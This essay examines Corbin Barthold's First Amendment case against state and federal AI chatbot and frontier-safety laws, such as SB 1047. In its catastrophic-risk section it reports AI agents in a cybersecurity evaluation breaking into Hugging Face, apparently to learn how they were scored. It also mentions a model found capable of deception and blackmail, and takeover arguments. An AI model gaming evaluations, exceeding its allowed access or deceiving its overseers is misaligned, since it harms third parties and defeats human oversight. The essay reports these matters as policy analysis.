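Barthold's discussion of legislation starts with *Brown*, the violent video game case. The Court held that a state may keep material from minors if it is obscene for them, but has no "free-floating power to restrict ideas to which children may be exposed". Barthold adds the appellate judge Richard Posner's argument that people who will vote at 18 need to form their views on uncensored speech before then. *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not* (Calvert, 2026) also treats *Brown* as strong protection for new media. But two of the justices who voted to strike down the law, Samuel Alito and John Roberts, did not join the majority's reasoning. They warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. They might have that worry about a companion chatbot that remembers a lonely teenager's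 secrets.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the case about age checks on pornography sites, is the regulators' best precedent. The Texas law applied to websites where more than a third of the content was sexual material harmful to minors. Barthold insists that the decision covers "that category—and that category alone". Joel Thayer disagrees, arguing in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) that chatbots are interactive services, not modern public squares, and that legislatures may require accounts, age checks and parental oversight.

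Barthold's reading is closer to what the Court wrote, since the milder test it applied to the Texas law depended on minors having no right to see the material. But Texas could require an age check for an entire site, including its lawful pages. A state might cite that against a companion app with a lot of sexual role-play, though it would have a harder time doing so against a general-purpose chatbot.

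The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18. Barthold considers the ban content-based and expects it to fail strict scrutiny. He writes that teenagers use these chatbots for harmless role-play, religious discussion and emotional support, and that the state cannot suppress all of that just because a few teenagers have harmful exchanges. He also doubts that the state has a compelling interest in limiting minors to speech that legislators consider emotionally safe.

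Barthold's explanation of why the ban is content-based is thin. He says it targets "messages conveyed through conversation", but conversation is a way of speaking, not a subject, and Hawley could reply that the bill regulates simulated relationships whatever the topic. Andy Jung, then Barthold's colleague at TechFreedom, gives a better explanation in Techdirt's *Don’t Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*. He points to the bill's wording, which singles out chatbots capable of "friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication". Instead of a ban, Jung wants lawmakers to require parental controls or safeguards against sexual conversations.

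The ban does look vulnerable on this point, because it treats a 17-year-old like an eight-year-old and gives parents no say. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a ban in California in October 2025 because he thought adolescents needed to learn to use AI safely. The GUARD Act was still a bill when Barthold and Jung criticized it in March 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

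### Checking everyone's age

A rule for minors also affects adults, because a company has to find out which users are minors. Barthold objects that users must hand over identity documents or face scans to reach lawful speech, and that people who cannot or will not do so lose access. He fears a "papers please" society. He is less worried about age estimation, where a service infers a user's age from signs such as behavior or a credit card, though he notes that determined teenagers can get around any system.

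Barthold would allow a chatbot to ask for proof of age only when a user's prompt called for something that minors have no right to receive, such as a sexually explicit story. Someone who wanted help with chemistry homework would not have to prove their age. This approach suits explicit material well, but it would do less about the harm alleged in *Garcia*, where an attachment grew over months and the last message looked innocent. It would also require the company to judge each prompt, which would itself reduce privacy.

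### California's SB 243 and Florida's SB 482

California already has a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. It requires reminders to take a break, at least every three hours when the operator knows the user is a minor. Barthold objects that "you should take a break" is the government's opinion, which the company must present as its own. He is right that the reminder isn't a plain statement of fact, as a notice that the user is talking to software would be.

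Barthold objects less to the duty to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, and a referral reaches the person at the moment of need, so he thinks the rule could conceivably survive strict scrutiny. He dislikes that private people can sue to enforce it, and he predicts that nervous companies will display hotline numbers at "odd and annoying moments". The statute limits these suits to people who have suffered an actual injury, which should keep out some of the opportunists he has in mind, but those who qualify can claim at least $1,000 for each violation.

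Barthold's main complaint about SB 243 is that it will make chatbots abandon people in distress. He would require the crisis referral and let the conversation continue. But SB 243 may already permit that. It calls for a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and a chatbot can comfort someone without producing any. Barthold acknowledges this reading in a footnote but thinks it is too generous to the drafters, because a cautious company will simply end the conversation. His prediction is fair, but a court that wanted to save the law could adopt the milder reading. Barthold said in TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* that the lawful options are narrow "and legislatures are not finding them", but California seems to have come close to finding one for crisis referrals.

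Florida's SB 482 would have required companion chatbots to tell minors that they were not human, at the start of each conversation and every hour after that. Barthold would apply the lenient test for factual disclosures only to commercial transactions and the prevention of deception, and he thinks hardly any teenager mistakes a chatbot for a human. Even under the lenient test, he considers an hourly notice unduly burdensome and compares it to Europe's cookie pop-ups. He thinks a weekly notice might be acceptable and a ban on chatbots that falsely claim to have bodies is conceivable.

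Barthold is less sure elsewhere that users will stay detached from chatbots. On the FIRE podcast he predicted that normal, well-adjusted people would form very close relationships with them and treat them "a lot like they are conscious". If so, an occasional reminder is less infantilizing than he says, though an hourly one might still be too much.

The Florida bill would also have required a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. Barthold relies on Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Brown* that such rules are the government's own restrictions, "subject only to parental veto". He would rather states encourage controls that parents can set themselves. But parents who have never heard of Character.AI will not set its controls, and with a consent rule they would at least learn that their child wants to use it. Judges may also be more receptive to consent rules than Barthold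 expects, since a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in 2026 on a social media law that also depends on parental consent. The Florida bill, SB 482, died when the regular legislative session ended in March 2026, though Barthold thought it might return in a special session.

### Professional advice and *Chiles v. Salazar*

Barthold criticizes New York's S7263 most harshly. The measure, a bill when he wrote, would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that amounts to practicing medicine, law, psychology or another licensed profession without a license. He calls it protectionism that would hurt the poor most, since many of them cannot afford a lawyer or doctor. He also says it would deter companies from letting chatbots explain a statute or survey treatment options.

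The case for the bill is that a person who gave the same advice without a license would be breaking the law, and that bad advice can hurt patients whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. What the bill covers depends on what counts as unlicensed practice. Anyone may publish a guide to divorce law, so a chatbot might be allowed to explain the law in general terms. But users ask chatbots about their own divorces and symptoms, and answers to those questions look much more like practice. A company that could not tell which answers were legal would probably have its chatbot refuse both kinds of question, as Barthold fears.

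Barthold relies on *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. He also expected *Chiles v. Salazar*, a licensed counselor's challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, to support his argument. Soon after his paper came out, the Court ruled for the counselor. It held that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated based on viewpoint because it let her help a young client accept being gay but not help one who wanted to change.

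*Chiles* strengthens Barthold's argument that professional advice is still speech. It helps him less against S7263, which does not discriminate by viewpoint because it would forbid a chatbot's legal or medical advice regardless of the position taken. The counselor in *Chiles* was also a person with her own free-speech rights, so Barthold still needs his argument about readers' rights to extend the ruling to chatbots.

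He would accept a narrower New York law. It could prohibit chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a license or telling users that they don't need to consult a doctor and should just take ivermectin. It could perhaps also require a notice that a hired lawyer owes the user special duties and can be sued for getting things wrong. *NIFLA* leaves room for more, because the Court there approved of malpractice suits as a traditional way to regulate professional conduct. A state could try to extend those suits to chatbots that take on a particular person's case, without banning the advice beforehand.

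## Frontier safety bills, catastrophic risk and federal preemption

The chatbot laws that Barthold attacks regulate what a chatbot may say to its users. Other bills address the danger that a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, could help kill large numbers of people. These bills mostly govern how a company builds and tests a model before releasing it, so they show how far his speech argument extends.

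### SB 1047 and the coalition letter

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. He told Lawfare that the idea grew out of dinners and salons with AI experts, who worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. The final bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as costly modifications of such models. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* summarises as mass casualties or comparably grave harm to public safety.

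A developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, test its model before release, guard it against theft, keep the ability to shut it down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

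The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to JD Supra's *SB 1047*, he objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards even to basic functions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. This warning suggests that the bill covered too little, in contrast to the industry's complaints.

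TechFreedom, where Barthold then worked, had asked Newsom for the veto in an August letter signed with seven other organisations, including his later employer, NetChoice (2024). Barthold did not sign the letter, so it is evidence of TechFreedom's position but not necessarily of his.

The signatories' main objection was that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They quoted eight of California's members of Congress, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what people do with their products. But the bill required only reasonable care, a much lower standard. Punishing the person who misuses a model is also a poor remedy when that person has killed thousands of people and cannot compensate anyone.

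The signatories also called the harms "entirely theoretical". Nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties, and they cited academic research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own and so pose no existential threat. Wiener thinks the legislature should act before the risks cause harm. At a later conference, Capitol Weekly reported, he pointed out that OpenAI had rated its newest model a medium risk for helping to create weapons and that Anthropic had found one of its own models capable of deception and blackmail. Wiener's argument is stronger. Legislators who want to prevent a first disaster cannot wait for one to happen, and the research the signatories cited is much less convincing now that companies run models as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks.

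Their complaint about drafting was stronger. A state agency could have revised the definition of a covered model, and the cost threshold depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute", although large buyers negotiate their own prices. That uncertainty would have mattered to a company near the threshold, but the legislature could have fixed it without abandoning the bill.

Finally, the signatories feared for California's technology industry. They wrote that some of the mandates went beyond the EU's AI Act, and that amendments had reduced a promised public computing cluster for researchers to a feasibility study. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who helped shape the bill, called it "pretty modest" in 80,000 Hours' *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He suspected that some opponents worried less about its contents than that other states would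 copy it, or that it would be a first step towards shutting down AI development.

Newsom then appointed a working group, whose March 2025 report became the basis of a new bill, SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. He signed the bill that September. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow their safety protocols and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it omits SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. TechCrunch's *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed* describes the approach as "transparency without liability".

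### How far the speech argument reaches

The coalition letter did not mention free speech. Barthold's paper makes a free-speech argument, but he does not apply it to frontier safety laws, and his statements suggest different answers about whether it would cover them. He would let states regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and data practices, yet he counts the choice of training data and alignment objectives as editorial control. On FIRE's *Tech check*, the July 2025 podcast on which he discussed *Garcia*, he wanted to stop states from regulating "AI model training" as well as outputs. He also described audits of model development as an attempt by the "professional managerial class" to take control of the models.

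Suppose a state requires developers to test, before release, whether a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Biologists would question the model in a laboratory and record how far someone could get with its answers. The rule would not limit what the company could train the model to say or which answers users could receive. So far, this resembles the cybersecurity rules that Barthold accepts.

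Barthold might object to requiring companies to publish the results. He cites *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny to a California law and blocked its requirement that websites report how their content might harm minors. He has similar doubts about Utah's HB 452, which exposes the maker of a therapy chatbot to liability if it fails to maintain a detailed safety policy and extensive information about how it trained the model. He fears that such duties could become an indirect way to discourage chatbots from discussing emotions. SB 53 also makes companies write about the dangers of their own products. But a virus test produces a measurement, not an opinion about lawful material like the ones the websites had to give. That makes its result more like the factual disclosures Barthold accepts, such as nutrition labels and most securities disclosures.

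A ban on releasing a model that fails the test is harder to reconcile with his theory. Readers would lose the whole model, including its help with poetry and algebra, because of its answers on one subject. A court that agreed with Barthold would apply strict scrutiny. The state would easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass death, so the dispute would be over whether requiring the model to refuse dangerous requests would achieve the same thing. That requirement might be enough if the company runs the model on its own computers. It would be less effective if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because other people could then retrain the model to stop refusing.

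Some dangerous instructions also get less protection than ordinary speech. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. An AI company would not concede this, so the ruling only partly supports a state's case.

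The speech argument is weakest when a model acts. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a model that breaks into computers, even if everything it writes to its users is protected.

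Rules on training data are more difficult. A ban on training with stolen medical records seems to fall within Barthold's exception for data practices. Yet in *Sorrell*, which he cites to show that bare facts can be speech, the Court struck down Vermont's limits on selling pharmacy records and using them for marketing. The Court objected mainly that Vermont had singled out particular speakers and messages, so a general privacy rule should fare better, but the precedent still makes his exception less secure than it sounds. A rule that training data must represent every political opinion equally would almost certainly fail. Barthold calls such rules "media socialism", and *Moody* supports his position.

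Suppose the state orders developers to remove papers on making viruses deadlier from their training data. This rule has the same purpose as the laboratory test, but it selects texts by subject and limits what the model can learn. Under Barthold's theory, the state would be interfering with an editor and would have to explain why tests and refusals were not enough. To avoid this dispute, a legislature could require testing and security but leave the choice of texts to the developer.

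Developers might also complain that a law like SB 1047 singles them out. To mock a Minnesota proposal to exclude AI from the free-speech clause of the state's constitution, Barthold recalls a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on large quantities of paper and ink, which only the biggest newspapers had to pay. Computing power is arguably to an AI model what paper and ink are to a newspaper, and SB 1047 would have applied only to developers who used the most of it. But the Court objected to the tax because Minnesota could not justify treating a few newspapers differently, and California could at least argue that the largest models are the most likely to have dangerous new abilities.

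### Catastrophic risk

Barthold describes two possible futures for AI as a medium of expression. In the first, AI is helpful and very capable but will not become superintelligent any time soon, and he thinks courts should treat it like any other new medium. In the second, it powerfully shapes what people think. He compares this to Marxism, which once seemed likely to sweep the world. After some "regrettable hiccups", the Supreme Court trusted Americans to hear Marxist ideas and judge for themselves. Barthold expects both futures to be good, and he would not let the government control what AI says in either.

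Barthold raises a third possibility in a footnote, that AI could become superhuman and want to manipulate or harm people. He calls this "such a speculative concern, it's hard to know what to do with it". It reminds him of stripping newspapers of their rights because a Bond villain might secretly take control of them all. He suspects that some people who raise such dangers mainly want a more powerful government, which he says would be a better tool for a hostile AI.

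His last point deserves serious attention. If one office could dictate the output of every model, any person or machine that captured that office would control them all. But this is not a strong argument against testing and security rules, which leave control of the models divided among many parties. The newspaper comparison is less convincing, because an AI agent, unlike a newspaper, can affect the world without a person reading its output and acting on it.

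Barthold writes in the paper that fear of AI "is not baseless". In June 2025 he published two essays on Substack, "AI and the End of the World" and "More Thoughts on AI", the second subtitled "It's coming for our minds and our hearts". He also discussed "doomers" on *AI frontiers with Corbin Barthold*, a joint podcast episode with CEI, a free-market think tank.

Barthold wrote that autumn in *Tech Progress in Weimar America* that his first hope was to preserve the constitutional republic, and his second was that the country would not abandon technological progress, especially in AI. He thought Republicans would commit "an act of deep societal self-harm" if they turned against it. In the same post he recalled warning of a constitutional crisis when the Trump administration sent men to a prison in El Salvador, which shows that his distrust of government power extends beyond opponents of AI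 companies.

In his December 2025 *City Journal* article, "Can MAGA Unite with the Tech Right?", Barthold warns about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. He objects to its "unmoored utilitarianism" and likens its abstract reasoning to that of the French Revolution and of people who want to "bomb the data centers". The last phrase appears to refer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. Barthold argues that companies are at least accountable to the market, while groups that claim to serve humanity are often accountable to nobody. But markets discipline a company for harm to its customers, and most people killed by an engineered epidemic would never have been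 customers of the company whose model helped create it.

None of this addresses the safety advocates' reasoning, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said that developers grow AI systems somewhat like organisms, and that the systems already do things nobody asked for. He argued that if developers make them much smarter before learning to give them good aims, the systems will rearrange the world for their own purposes, and "we die as a side effect". The argument assumes that those unwanted drives will survive as models improve, and that the models will become too powerful to stop. Barthold could dispute either assumption, but he doesn't do so in any detail.

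Barthold's paper came out when warnings of AI catastrophe had become less common. More than 30,000 people had signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, but by March 2026 the public had largely stopped talking about an AI apocalypse, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Four months later, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

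These agents were not superhuman and do not seem to have aimed to harm anyone, so the episode falls well short of what Soares predicts. But it fits neither of Barthold's two futures, because the agents did their damage without needing to persuade anyone. A government can respond to that risk with rules on testing, containment and security, and his First Amendment theory would permit most of them.

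### The moratorium and preemption

Companies would need the First Amendment less if Congress preempted, or overrode, state AI laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI-specific rules for ten years. General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. The sponsors later cut the period to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Populist conservatives had called it an amnesty for big technology companies, and Barthold said some also feared it would block child safety measures.

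Ari Cohn of FIRE, who appeared with Barthold on the podcast, gave the usual argument for preemption. He said that a company facing 50 sets of rules will tend to follow the strictest, so California or New York would end up setting policy for the whole country, and that small companies would suffer most because they cannot afford the lawyers. Similar concerns had come up on Barthold's own podcast. Episode 397 was about whether regulation was futile, and the notes for episode 398, TechFreedom's *AI Policy Potpourri (Part Two)*, included the suggestion that 600 state AI bills "might be 600 too many". After the vote, Barthold discussed why the moratorium had died with Matt Perault, by then at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in TechFreedom's *The State of AI Regulation*. They also discussed whether to regulate outcomes instead of models, as the coalition had urged Newsom to do.

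Barthold had mixed feelings about the moratorium. On the FIRE podcast he said its ten-year length was "kind of insane" and the drafters should have been more careful about what it covered, but he called the idea "directionally correct". In *City Journal* he wrote that the moratorium "went too far" because its sponsors had no plan for federal rules, and he told the industry to remain open to reasonable legal guardrails.

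In the same article, Barthold praises the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including its proposal to cut funds to states that try to stifle AI development. This praise is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the moratorium, since a state could lose money for regulating AI before any federal rules existed to replace its own. It also fits poorly with the endorsement of federalism in the statement of conservative principles he signed that autumn. The proposal also has legal limits. Congress may attach clear and relevant conditions to federal grants, but a president generally cannot add new ones without authority from Congress.

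Barthold's greatest fear about state regulation is a culture war over AI. He expects left-leaning states to make developers liable whenever a model's results differ between demographic groups, even if nobody intended to discriminate, and he thinks developers would then skew their models to avoid lawsuits. He hoped that Texas and Florida would respond with "colorblind" mandates, though he predicted that Republican states would do "equally stupid things". He joked that Justice Neil Gorsuch might then learn to like the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state laws that burden trade between states. Gorsuch wrote the 2023 opinion that let California ban pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the farms were outside the state. After that decision, companies can't count on the doctrine to defeat a state AI law that treats local and outside firms alike.

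On 11 December 2025, four days after Barthold's article went online, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he also asked his advisers to draft a federal framework for Congress. The White House published it on 20 March 2026, as Barthold was finishing his paper. Barthold commented only on its provisions for children, writing that Congress would be on safer constitutional ground if it promoted parental controls than if it required them. He also objected to a draft federal bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn had released on 18 March, because it would impose a duty of care on AI services.

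Preemption was still under negotiation in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, though Trump can still veto what they pass. Democrats are unlikely to displace state laws without substantial federal rules to replace them. Barthold asked for federal rules in *City Journal*, but his First Amendment objections to state laws would also apply to any federal rules that restrict what chatbots say.
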